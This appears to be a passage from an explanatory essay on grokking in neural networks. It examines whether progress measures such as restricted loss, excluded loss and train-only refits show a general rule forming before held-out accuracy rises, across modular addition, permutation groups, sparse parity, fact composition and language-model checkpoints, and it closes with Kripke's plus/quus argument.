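Between the plateau and the end of cleanup, the memorizing component shrinks and the circuit grows, and either change alone would have corrected the held-out answer. If the memorizing component had shrunk from 9 to 1 while the circuit stayed at 6, the loss would have been about 0.25. If the circuit had grown from 6 to 12 while the memorizing component stayed at 9, the loss would have been about 0.05. So the sudden improvement doesn't prove that the network was only removing memorized answers. The continued fall in restricted loss suggests that both changes were under way.

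Google PAIR, the research group behind the study by Pearce and colleagues, found the same removal stage in a simpler task, in which most of the input digits are distractions. Most of the network's weights moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one. Held-out loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights connected to the distracting digits. Training loss rose slightly just beforehand, because shrinking the weights made the network's predictions a little less confident. The invented example has a similar small rise. The modulo-113 networks don't seem to have ended with a higher training loss, since Nanda and colleagues found it slightly lower after generalization.

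The example is too simple in two ways. First, its excluded loss rises mostly during cleanup, whereas in the main run excluded loss had levelled off by the time cleanup began. By epoch 9,400, what was left of memorization must already have been poor at answering the training pairs on its own, yet it was still strong enough to spoil the held-out answers. This makes sense if it raised many wrong answers by irregular amounts. The second simplification is that the example raises only one wrong answer, by a fixed amount. On a held-out pair, the right answer has to beat all 112 wrong answers, and a component too noisy to give right answers can still raise one wrong answer above the right one.

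In the example, held-out loss also falls from 15 to about 3 before any held-out answer changes, but in the main run it stayed flat. Perhaps the circuit's contribution remained small compared with the leftovers until shortly before the transition, which would agree with the late dates in the 2022 write-up. Or perhaps the memorizing component became more disruptive on held-out pairs as the circuit grew. Restricted and excluded loss can't distinguish between these possibilities, because neither measures what the memorizing component does to held-out pairs.

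### Whether the delay comes from a coarse score

The delay may have a less remarkable explanation, which is that accuracy hides gradual improvement. Accuracy ignores how close a network came to choosing the right answer, so the network could improve steadily while its accuracy stayed low. Its accuracy would then rise suddenly if the right answers to many questions became its top choices at about the same time. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 about large language models, some of which appear to gain abilities suddenly as they get bigger.

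An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of scoring rises from 3% to 59%. Scoring each digit separately would show the steady progress. Nanda and colleagues cite a real example from Wei and colleagues (2022), who found that large language models made abrupt jumps on many benchmarks while their loss decreased smoothly as the models got larger.

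Grokking differs from that effect in that its delay remains when loss, the obvious finer score, replaces accuracy. Held-out loss is flat throughout circuit formation, and its eventual fall is also sudden.

The held-out loss looks flat on a logarithmic scale, where a modest early improvement would be easy to overlook. Balcells's plot of the run's losses covers more than seven powers of ten because the final losses are so small, so a fall from 15 to 3, like the one in the invented example, would lower the line by less than a tenth of the plot's height. It would be worth printing the actual values between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 to check for such a fall. Even so, an improvement of that size would be tiny compared with the later fall of about seven powers of ten, which would still be sudden.

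Other scores might be more sensitive than loss. On the invented held-out pair, the right answer already ranks second out of 113 on the plateau. Accuracy still counts that pair as wrong, and average loss may not reflect the high rank, since a few pairs with very confident wrong answers can dominate the average. A researcher could test this by recording the rank of the right answer for each held-out pair at epoch 9,000. If the circuit favours the right answer on every pair, that answer should tend to rank well above the middle, even where it isn't first.

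Part of the coarse-score argument still holds. Apart from the choice of frequencies, restricted loss is calculated entirely from the network's outputs, the logits for all 12,769 pairs. So the early progress was visible in the outputs to someone who looked at the whole table of logits at once and knew what pattern to look for. Scores such as accuracy and loss miss it because they take each pair separately and then average the results. A wave that runs across the whole table can be weak compared with the noise on every single pair and still stand out clearly over thousands of them.

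## Checking that the measurement did not supply the rule

Restricted loss and excluded loss both depend on choices that Nanda and colleagues made from outside the network. They took the key frequencies from the finished network and applied them to much earlier checkpoints. Their filter also combines the outputs for all 12,769 pairs, whereas the network handles one pair at a time. Either choice could add some of the rule to what is being measured. A good way to find out how much is to work out how a network with no rule would score.

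### Frequencies chosen with hindsight

Nanda and colleagues' way of choosing the key frequencies leaves out any that died out during training, as frequency 25 did in 575-lab's run. It can also make random drift look like steady growth. If the strengths of the 56 frequencies drifted at random and a researcher plotted only the five that ended up strongest, on average those five would seem to have climbed steadily. This is because a random drift that ends at a given height has, on average, covered half of it by the halfway point. The smooth growth of the five weights α is therefore weaker evidence of steady construction than it looks.

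Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, object that people have to identify a circuit before they can track it, which leaves room for subjective bias. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a more basic objection to an earlier theoretical analysis of modular addition, which is that breaking the weights into waves presupposes that waves are relevant to the task. It acknowledges that ablations give strong evidence that the waves matter in trained networks, but argues that ablations don't explain why training should produce waves.

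Nanda and colleagues offer a partial remedy in a footnote. At each checkpoint, one can remove each of the 56 frequencies in turn, calculate the excluded loss each time, and record the largest value. This doesn't require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. They say the resulting plots were "broadly similar" and left them out of the paper. If so, the network's answers on the training data came to depend on some frequency during the plateau.

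The remedy still shows only the largest value at each checkpoint, which could belong to one frequency at epoch 5,000 and to another at epoch 9,000. The curve therefore can't show whether the frequencies the network ended up using ranked highest throughout. Removing a single frequency also understates the network's dependence on waves when it uses five. And the footnote has no equivalent for restricted loss, the measure that bears on whether the rule was present. Plotting all 56 values at every checkpoint would show which frequencies rose and fell, and anyone with the saved weights could do it.

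Measures that don't involve frequencies also avoid hindsight, but they are less specific. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over independent directions. The measure's threshold was close to 0.61 in all five runs, even though they generalized at anywhere from 9,200 to 26,500 steps. However, the measure also fell in a simpler network without attention that did not grok. That network's activity had become concentrated, but its alignment with the waves relevant to addition was only about 0.05 at the end of training.

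Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses a measure with a closer link to the task. It groups held-out pairs by their correct answer and divides the average squared distance between groups by the average squared distance within them, using the network's features just before the output layer. Golwala flags the point where this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came an average of 950 steps before the network reached 95% held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of 250. In a single run on addition, it came 400 steps before. Part of each lead may fall within the rise in accuracy, because Golwala counts to 95% accuracy rather than to the first visible improvement. The measure requires the correct answers for the held-out pairs but not the finished network, and it gives some independent support for the idea that a network's features become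 organized by sum before its answers reflect this.

### Outputs pooled across pairs

After Fourier filtering, the logit for 7 on the held-out pair (70, 50) also depends on the outputs for the 34 or so training pairs that sum to 7, which the network may have memorized. A researcher could therefore get the right answer for (70, 50) from a network that contains nothing about that pair.

The following calculation gives the size of this effect. It is idealized and not a published experiment. Take a pure lookup table that gives a logit of *M* to the right answer on every training pair. Every other logit is 0, including all 113 logits on each held-out pair. About 30% of the pairs with any given sum are training pairs, so the average logit over those pairs is 0.3*M* for the right answer and 0 for the rest. A lone spike like this is an equal mixture of all 56 frequencies, and the filter keeps five.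 For a pair with sum *s*, it leaves candidate *c* with

$$0.3\,M\cdot\frac{2}{113}\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\cos(w_k(s-c))$$

plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. For the right answer all five cosines are 1, which gives about 0.027*M*.

The training loss limits how large *M* can reasonably be. With *M* = 20, the table has a training loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, comparable to the real network's after memorization. After filtering, the right answer gets 0.53 and the best wrong answers get about 0.28. The right answer therefore comes first for nearly every sum, and the exceptions are sums that happen to have unusually few training pairs. Restricted accuracy would be close to 100% even though the table does no addition.

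A real network would probably have lower restricted accuracy than this, because its logits on held-out pairs are irregular rather than flat. If they typically varied by 5, noise of about 0.2 would remain after filtering, nearly as much as the lead of 0.25. Still, the filtered network's accuracy, which Nanda and colleagues cite as a sign of early generalization, is weak evidence on its own.

A fall in restricted loss is harder to attribute to memorization. The lookup table would score about 4.2, compared with 4.73 for guessing evenly. If the table also answered (50, 70) whenever it had stored (70, 50), it would cover 51% of the pairs and score about 3.9. To reach a restricted loss of 1, the original table would need an *M* of about 180, nine times the value inferred from its training loss. Memorization could therefore explain only a small early fall in restricted loss.

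The lookup table shows that restricted test loss can start to fall even when the rule-aligned part of the outputs has not begun to support generalization. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which splits the outputs of networks on a 48-by-48 table in a similar way, takes such a fall to mean that it has. The risk of misreading the curve also grows with the number of frequencies the filter keeps. A filter that kept all 56 would give the lookup table's right answers a logit of 6 and a restricted loss of about 0.25, and every answer would be correct.

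Excluded loss hardly changes in this control. Removing the key frequencies lowers the right answer's logit on a training pair from 20 to about 19.5, and the loss stays below one millionth. Removing any other five frequencies would give the same result, because the spike contains all 56 equally. This also deals with much of the hindsight problem, because nobody could find a set that a lookup table depended on, even by choosing from all 3.8 million possible sets.

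A high excluded loss also implies that the logits on held-out pairs contain waves at the key frequencies, even though the loss is computed only on training pairs. Suppose instead that the logits on training pairs consisted entirely of these waves and the logits on held-out pairs contained none. Averaged over the whole table, the waves would have only 30% of their strength, so the filter would subtract only 30% of them from each training pair's logits. The remaining 70% would still give the right answers, with a loss below 0.001.

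### Filtering one input at a time

Filtering each pair separately avoids the pooling problem. The angle method produces cosine waves across each pair's 113 logits, so a researcher can keep those waves without using any other pair. The lookup table's logits for a held-out pair are all equal, and they remain equal after filtering.

Nanda and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the finished network by keeping only the ten cosine and sine patterns in the neurons' output. Loss fell by half, to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so the finished network's waves exist on individual inputs and are not a product of averaging.

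For earlier checkpoints, the closest published evidence comes from different networks. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained one-layer transformers with nearly the same layout as Nanda and colleagues' main network, but with a different training procedure and only 20% of the pairs. At each checkpoint they chose the eight frequencies with the most energy on the training pairs, so they needed neither the finished network nor the held-out answers. They had chosen the number eight based on earlier trial runs. They then filtered the network's logits one input at a time.

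At modulus 113, the filtered logits reached 50% accuracy on held-out pairs before the unfiltered network in all 10 runs, by a median of about 810 updates. They also reached 90% first in all 10, by about 740 updates. Including four other groups of runs, at moduli 61, 89 and 149, the filtered logits reached 50% first in 49 of 50 runs. At modulus 61, they reached 90% later than the unfiltered network in all 20 runs, probably because those networks used more than eight frequencies. These results support the account that leftover memorization hides a working method, because the calculation used only the network's own output on each input, and removing part of that output improved the answers. But the leads were hundreds of updates long, in runs that lasted 9,300 to 14,000 updates at modulus 113, so they don't show that the network had a complete method thousands of updates before its behaviour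 showed it.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan excluded from that comparison any held-out pair whose mirror image was in the training set. Since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, a network can answer (50, 70) by memorizing (70, 50). When their networks, trained on addition modulo 113, first got all the training pairs right, they answered 28% of these mirrored pairs correctly, but only 0.06% of the other held-out pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on a random 30% of pairs, so about three in ten of its held-out pairs should have a mirror in the training set. Some of the few held-out pairs that the plateau checkpoint answers correctly may be memorized mirrors, so a test of its early generalization should score mirrored pairs separately.

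### Rebuilding the weights

Some measurements repair the network before testing it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with a single layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97. In the hardest condition, 30% of the training answers were wrong, and the trained networks got 0.40% of held-out pairs right, which is worse than chance. Swaroop then read four numbers from each neuron: its main frequency, and the phase (the starting point of the wave) in its weights for *a*, for *b* and for the output. Discarding everything else and rebuilding all the weights as ideal waves raised the networks' accuracy to 95.8%.

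The rebuilding supplied much of the structure itself, so its result does not show that the failed networks contained an almost perfect adder. It kept 1,024 numbers from about 74,500 weights and gave every neuron a clean wave of full strength. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, with random phases for *a* and *b* and each output phase set to their sum. At the same size, these networks averaged 98.5% without training. This suggests that the template accounts for most of the score once the phases obey that relation.

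The relation itself came from the trained networks. Among neurons with clearly periodic weights, the output phase matched the sum of the input phases almost exactly at every level of wrong answers. Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights and concludes that the procedure alone does not create the accuracy. This is good evidence that the failed networks contained an important part of the method, but not that they used it, since their actual answers were worse than chance.

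### The train-only refit

A milder intervention, the train-only refit, replaces only the output layer. The researcher freezes a checkpoint's internal features, fits a new output layer to them using only the training pairs, and tests it on the held-out pairs. The new layer never goes into the network, so training continues as before. The researcher doesn't have to choose frequencies. In a lookup table with one neuron for each stored pair, no neuron would activate on a held-out pair, so the refit could do no better than chance.

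Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used this test in their main experiment, which trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 31. They used trial runs to choose the training settings and a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000, and fixed both before drawing 20 new sets of starting weights and 20 new splits. Each split had 768 training pairs and 193 held-out pairs.

In all 20 runs, the network answered every training pair correctly throughout the window, and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The refit was first recorded at 90% at update 6,500 in every run. The network reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, at least 3,100 updates later. At update 6,000, the refit was above 70% and the network was no higher than 5.7%. Training loss stayed near 1.5, compared with 3.43 for uniform guessing,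 so the networks were much less confident than Nanda and colleagues' network on its plateau.

They also measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden features that depends only on *a* + *b*. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, starting below and ending well above the 1/32 (0.031) expected of a lookup table with one neuron per stored pair. By this measure, the networks changed mainly by losing variation that did not depend on the sum. Total variation in the features shrank to about a fifth of its original size, while the part that depends on the sum grew by only 22 to 31%. If the rest had stayed the same size, the fraction would have reached only about 0.024.

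The fixed window is a strength, because a researcher who picks the window afterwards can usually find one that looks good. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also report a failure in an experiment modulo 23. They set a stricter condition in advance, that the training loss must not fall while the network climbs to 90%. They required 18 of 20 runs to meet it, but only 10 did. This weakens their claim about flat loss more than their claim about the refit.

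### Whether the refit finds a rule or learns one

A refit involves some learning of its own, so it might learn addition from generic features. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that almost any smooth target can be decoded from a large enough set of random features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models, therefore compares each fitted readout with three controls: the same readout on the untrained network, on the input words alone, and on random numbers. If the readout does well on any of these, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what that network learned.

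For addition, the obvious control is to refit early features, which Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did in a separate experiment modulo 101, again with 512 neurons. In all 20 runs they display, the refit got at most 10% of held-out pairs right at update 1,000 and all of them right by update 40,000, when the network itself was still at only 25 to 47%. In two further runs they almost froze the output layer, which stalled feature learning, and the refit was still below 1% at update 40,000. The same fitting procedure failed on features that training had barely organized, so the procedure alone did not produce the addition rule. The comparison does not exactly match the plateau, because the network still got some training answers wrong when the refit began to improve.

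A successful refit also doesn't show that the information has only just appeared. One of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proofs concerns a constructed network whose features can express every function of *a* and *b* from the start. The refit classifies no held-out pairs correctly before training, and nearly all of them correctly after a single update. The update made the useful part of the features more prominent without adding information, and the fitting procedure favours prominent features because it penalizes large weights. In the experiments, the features also shrank during training while the penalty stayed fixed, so part of the refit's improvement could reflect their size rather than their arrangement.

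Even the order of events depends on the readout. In the transformers, the plain refit reached both 50% and 90% after the network in all 50 runs. It gave equal weight to every frequency, but when the network reached 50%, only 6 to 13 frequencies carried a signal that held up on unseen pairs. On the other frequencies the refit fitted memorized detail, and in one run that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan examined closely, its predictions from those frequencies were worse on held-out pairs than a constant guess. When they kept only the eight strongest frequencies, the refit reached 50% before the network in 49 of the 50 runs. A different fitting method, trained on the same kind of loss as the network, led the network by a median of less than 200 updates. The statement that the features were ready at update 6,500 therefore applies only to a particular kind of readout.

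### Which claim each check supports

The refit is evidence about whether a rule was present. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a readout of this kind measures what is accessible in the features, whether or not the network itself uses it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan likewise say that an early refit does not show that the network's own output layer follows the refit. To show that the network used the rule, a test has to work with the network's own outputs.

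| Check | Score of a pure lookup table | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted accuracy | close to 100% | neither, by itself |
| Restricted loss | about 4.2, or 3.9 with mirrored pairs | present, if the loss is far below this |
| One-input filter on held-out pairs | chance, apart from mirrored pairs | present, with a signal that reaches the logits |
| Train-only refit | chance | present |
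| Excluded loss | practically zero | used, on training pairs |

The evidence that the network was using the rule at the plateau checkpoint is stronger than the evidence for the rule's presence might suggest. Excluded loss had nearly finished rising by epoch 9,000, and neither hindsight nor pooling can produce a large rise in a network that only memorized. A network also can't depend on waves that it doesn't contain, so the same result supports presence. It doesn't measure how well the early method worked on held-out pairs. Restricted loss should measure that, but Nanda and colleagues show it as a curve and print no value for epoch 9,000. A value near 4 would be almost no evidence, while a value below 1 would be very hard to get from memorization.

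The most useful missing measurement is the accuracy of the plateau checkpoint's own logits on unmirrored held-out pairs, filtered one input at a time. The saved weights are public and the calculation is short. A plain refit at epoch 9,000 would be less informative. If it succeeded, it would support the claim that the network already contained the rule, but failure would be weak evidence against it, because the plain refit often lagged behind transformers that were already generalizing.

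## Testing whether the early signal appears in other tasks and networks

The measurements on the plateau checkpoint come from one arithmetic task and a single-layer network. If general methods usually form before a network's answers reflect them, similar measurements should find early signs in other tasks. Researchers have looked for these signs in tasks similar to modular addition, in parity (even-or-odd) tasks, in tasks that require combining a chain of facts, and in language models. The signal is clearest in the tasks most similar to modular addition, but even there a network can learn part of the method early and never learn the rest.

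### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, repeated the analysis on group composition. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Their main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both. Unlike in addition, the order matters. They trained a network with 128 neurons and no attention for 250,000 epochs on 40% of the 14,400 pairs.

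The method they found uses matrices where the modulo-113 network uses angles. Each rearrangement gets a matrix, a square grid of numbers, such that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. Turning by an angle is also a matrix operation, so Fourier multiplication is a special case in which each frequency is a separate representation. The main S₅ network used two representations, and its logits were roughly

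$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \alpha\,\chi_{\text{standard}}(abc^{-1}) + \beta\,\text{sign}(abc^{-1})$$

*abc*⁻¹ is the difference between the right answer and the candidate *c*. The standard term counts how many of the five objects that difference leaves in place and subtracts one. The right answer leaves all five in place and scores 4, while a candidate one swap away scores 2. The sign term is +1 if the difference takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. It therefore penalizes the closest wrong candidates, but by itself it cannot distinguish the right answer from the other 59 candidates with the same sign.

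Chughtai and colleagues adapted the two progress measures by filtering neuron activity instead of the logits. For restricted loss, they kept only the 17 directions in that activity that encode the matrix of the combined rearrangement. For excluded loss, they removed those directions and measured the loss on the training pairs. This works only if the memorizing component has no special tendency to use the same directions, which they state as an assumption.

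The main S₅ run went through the same three phases as the modulo-113 network, with the same changes in restricted and excluded loss, but more slowly. Memorization lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from epoch 2,200 to epoch 87,000, and cleanup from then to epoch 120,000. Chughtai and colleagues describe the phases as partly overlapping, and restricted loss kept falling through cleanup, as it did in the modulo-113 network.

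The sign representation appeared in the logits around epoch 250. The standard representation, which can solve the task, appeared around epoch 50,000. That was some 37,000 epochs before held-out loss dropped, but more than half of the circuit formation phase had already passed. A perfect sign representation would lower the loss from 4.79, the value for guessing evenly among 120 answers, to 4.09, so a small early fall in restricted loss could come from the sign representation alone.

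In experiments that varied network size, some networks never generalized, but these also learned the sign representation early. A network can therefore learn part of the final method without ever learning the rest.

The adapted filter also fits some tasks better than others. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups and measured their final losses, averaged over four runs each. On S₅, restricted loss was well below ordinary held-out loss, as expected if the filter removes only noise. For transformers trained on addition modulo 113, restricted loss was about 0.02 against an ordinary loss of about 0.0000003, so in at least some of those runs the filter must have removed something the network was using.

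Researchers also disagree about what the finished S₅ networks do. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one-layer networks trained on S₅ and on S₆, the rearrangements of six objects. They concluded that the networks break the task down using subgroups, smaller groups inside the full one, and not by multiplying matrices. This resembles the disagreement over the clock and the pizza. A measure that keeps or removes a whole representation can track progress toward either method, but it can't show which one the network was learning.

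### A target calculated before training

The hindsight problem is easier to avoid on these tasks. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the S₅ multiplication table alone which part of the embedding a good solution should use. That part is a set of 16 directions out of 120, and only two sets of that size qualify. They then measured how much of each network's embedding lay in the target directions. For a random embedding, the share is about 13%.

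All 20 networks had memorized the training pairs by step 390, but the median network didn't reach 95% held-out accuracy until step 64,050. The embeddings moved toward the target long before held-out accuracy rose. The median share was 54.5% when the networks reached 95% accuracy and 90.5% at the end of training. The target can be chosen without looking at a finished network, so this is good evidence that the early trend in the modulo-113 network was not just a result of choosing the winning frequencies afterwards.

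Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the trend has the causal effect on the delay that a progress measure is supposed to have. At step 5,000, they rotated the embeddings of five networks toward the target and changed nothing else. The remaining delay shrank in all five, by a median factor of 2.2. Rotating initial embeddings toward random directions did not shorten the delay.

The networks' outputs were less encouraging. At step 10,000, the sign representation made up 96% of the part of the logits that followed the group's structure, and that representation alone allows an accuracy of at most 1/60. The representation that eventually solved the task began to grow around the middle of the delay and overtook the sign representation only near the end. A researcher who measured group structure in general would have found plenty at step 10,000 and could easily have mistaken it for the final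 rule.

### Hidden progress without a hidden rule

In sparse parity, the input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. The network has to discover which bits matter. If four bits matter, knowing three of them does not help predict the answer. Barak and colleagues studied this task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Held-out accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly.

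They proved that training updates nevertheless carry useful information from the beginning. Each update pushes a neuron's weight on a bit by an amount that depends on the average of bit × answer over the inputs that activate the neuron. Suppose there are 51 bits, four of which matter, and a neuron starts with equal weights on all of them, so it is active when most bits are +1. Averaged over all possible inputs, the push has a size of about 0.00115 for each relevant bit and 0.00007 for each irrelevant one. The push is 16 times as large for the relevant bits, even though no single bit correlates with the answer. But the signal is so weak that an average over about 380,000 random examples would still contain as much sampling noise as signal.

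Barak and colleagues also proved that this kind of growth causes a long plateau in a simplified network that multiplies several weighted sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate set by the product of the others, so with four equal weights, the rate is the cube of their current size. If they start at 0.1, they take three quarters of the whole growth period to reach 0.2. Accuracy therefore rises late and steeply, even though the weights keep growing throughout.

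Their progress measure is how far the weights have moved from their starting values, which increases while the loss is still flat. Weight movement shows that training is making progress, but unlike finding a circuit, it doesn't identify a method or show that any part of the network could already give right answers. In their main experiments, the network saw new examples at every step, so no memorizing component could form and hide a working rule. The early answers were poor because the useful signal was still too small. Grokking appeared only in the experiments with a limited training set and weight decay.

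Sparse parity therefore supports the general point that a network can make progress while its accuracy stays flat, but not the stronger claim that the plateau checkpoint already contained a usable rule.

Even on a very simple task, the lead can be short. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* reports that in parity matching, where a network classifies two numbers as matching if both are odd or both are even, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before held-out loss.

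### Grokking without the expected intermediate step

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task further from arithmetic, in which transformers are trained to combine facts. For example, a network that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and where Michelle was born should be able to answer where Barack's wife was born. The natural method is to first identify Michelle, the bridge entity, and then recall her birthplace.

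The experiment used an invented world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The networks trained on every fact individually, but their training included combined questions about only 38,000 of them. The test used combined questions that involved the other 2,000. All the networks reused the same weights in every layer. This matters because a network must identify Michelle before it can retrieve her birthplace in a later layer, and ordinary transformers often can't use facts there that they learned to retrieve in an earlier layer.

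The researchers looked for the bridge entity with the logit lens, which translates a network's internal state at a middle layer into the answer it would give if it stopped there. They counted the intermediate step as found if that answer was the right bridge entity.

With ordinary training, the result resembled that of the modulo-113 network. The networks learned the training questions by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity began to appear reliably on the test questions. The final answers became reliable only after a million steps, so half of the method was readable long before the answers were right. But the networks were already using both steps on the facts they had seen in combined questions, and He and colleagues interpret the long delay as the networks gradually extending this method to the reserved facts.

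He and colleagues then changed the training data. In one version, they added combined questions that used each reserved fact in both positions. The networks generalized within 300,000 steps, and every correct test answer came with the right bridge entity. In another, they added questions that used reserved facts only in the second position. Held-out accuracy again rose late, so the curve looked like grokking, but the networks reached their answers without a recoverable bridge entity. The researchers call these networks "fake grokked".

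The missing bridge entity could have been present in a form that the logit lens can't decode. He and colleagues also don't report removing the entity from the other networks to check that their answers depended on it, so the lens results don't show that those networks used it.

Their transfer test provides separate evidence that the networks differed. They trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 old facts, and combined questions about the old facts only. Networks in which the bridge entity had appeared could immediately answer combined questions where the new fact came first. When the new fact came second, they still found the bridge entity but did not reach the answer. The "fake grokked" networks memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones in either position.

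So a late jump in accuracy does not prove that the intended circuit had been forming during the plateau. The limited transfer also means that even the networks that did show the bridge entity had learned something narrower than a general ability to combine any two facts. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a few changes to the data and one type of network, so how often this happens is unknown.

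### Checkpoints of language models

Some developers publish checkpoints from the training of language models, so researchers can look for early mechanisms there too. This is difficult because they fully understand the final method behind only a few of these models' abilities.

In a study of subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, and the circuit kept changing after the behaviour had settled. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the parts that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia models, a family released for this kind of research. They tracked one model with about a billion weights and ten training runs of a smaller one. The models learned agreement early, using a diffuse collection of neurons. In the larger model, two attention heads controlled agreement early in training and a different head controlled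 it later. If Yao and colleagues had looked only for the final head in early checkpoints, they could have concluded that the model had no method for agreement when it was already getting verbs right.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that Pythia models do worse than chance on a particular task early in training, then recover. In one model, the general language-modelling loss kept improving during the decline. Interventions on the models' internals showed a different causal arrangement during the dip, which could not be inferred from the mature circuit. Putting mature weights into the checkpoint from the low point moved its behaviour only partway toward the mature state. These results make the finished network a less reliable guide to earlier checkpoints.

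Other mechanisms also seem to form in pieces. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracks how OLMo-2 models learn to use labelled examples in a prompt. The models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint examined. Disabling 16 attention heads in the 1-billion-weight model at that checkpoint removed its preference for the repeated label, so the model was using those heads. Next, the models learned to withhold a label when none was repeated. Last, the 7-billion-weight model learned to find the label that belongs to the right class of example, which it could do after 630 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The 1-billion-weight model had still not learned this third part after 4 trillion tokens, so it never learned the full task, much like the permutation networks that learned the sign and then failed to generalize. The test used only 30 prompts of each kind, so the exact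 timing is uncertain.

Grokking itself may also occur in language models. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-weight model. Each of its layers contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found that accuracy on the questions rose some time after the model had memorized the texts. The delay was longer for texts it memorized later.

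They then recorded which experts the model used for each memorized text. Over training, the routes for different texts became more similar, and each route changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both trends correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute values between 0.92 and 0.99, while training loss tracked accuracy much less consistently.

These routes correlate with generalization, but they are not a known mechanism for it. Nobody has worked out what method the experts carry out, and Li and colleagues did not alter the routes to see whether the answers changed. They also calculated the correlations only on checkpoints where accuracy had already begun its lasting rise, so the correlations can't show that the signal came first. The evidence for mathematics is thin, because the reported rank correlation of 0.9487 is exactly what four checkpoints would give if two were tied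 and the rest were in perfect order. With so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the number of steps completed, would correlate as strongly.

"Memorized" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for the modulo-113 network. OLMoE saw most of its training text about once, so it could reach a low loss on a text by applying patterns from other texts, even before it had seen that text. Its low training loss may already have reflected generalization.

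### When an early signal can be found

The main modulo-113 network has three features that made its early progress measurable, and most of the other cases lack at least one of them.

Researchers knew the network's final method, at least well enough to say which frequencies to keep. On group tasks they can even calculate the target in advance, but Jeong and colleagues point out that their calculation has no meaning for tasks without that algebraic structure. In language models, the circuit may keep changing after the behaviour is stable, so it isn't clear which checkpoint should count as final.

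In the modular addition network, a filter could separate the generalizing circuit from the memorizing component, removing one and leaving most of the other intact. Ordinary facts have no structure comparable to that network's five frequencies. The logit lens can find a bridge entity, but it can't remove everything in a network that depends on that entity.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which gradually removed the memorized answers. Chughtai and colleagues also obtained grokking with dropout, another form of regularization, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But regularization may affect how long the plateau lasts more than whether a network can generalize at all. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the target directions from the start, their networks generalized after a median of 150 steps, and they still generalized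 with no weight decay. The plateau also depends on how the weights are updated. When the same researchers updated them after small batches of pairs instead of all the pairs at once, the S₅ networks memorized and generalized almost together, so there was no period when an early rule could have been hidden.

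## Judging the checkpoint by its answers, dispositions and purpose

At epoch 9,000, Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on its key frequencies to answer the training pairs but still got most held-out pairs wrong. Whether that amounts to following the rule for addition depends partly on what following a rule requires, which philosophers have disagreed about since Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* in 1982. They were writing about people and sometimes about calculating machines, so this section extends their arguments by applying them to the plateau checkpoint.

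### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, quaddition:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum she has done so far fits both functions, so her past answers can't refute the sceptic. Nor can she refute him by recalling an instruction, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them, because he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and asks whether any of those facts makes it true that she meant addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that Kripke considers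 and rejects.

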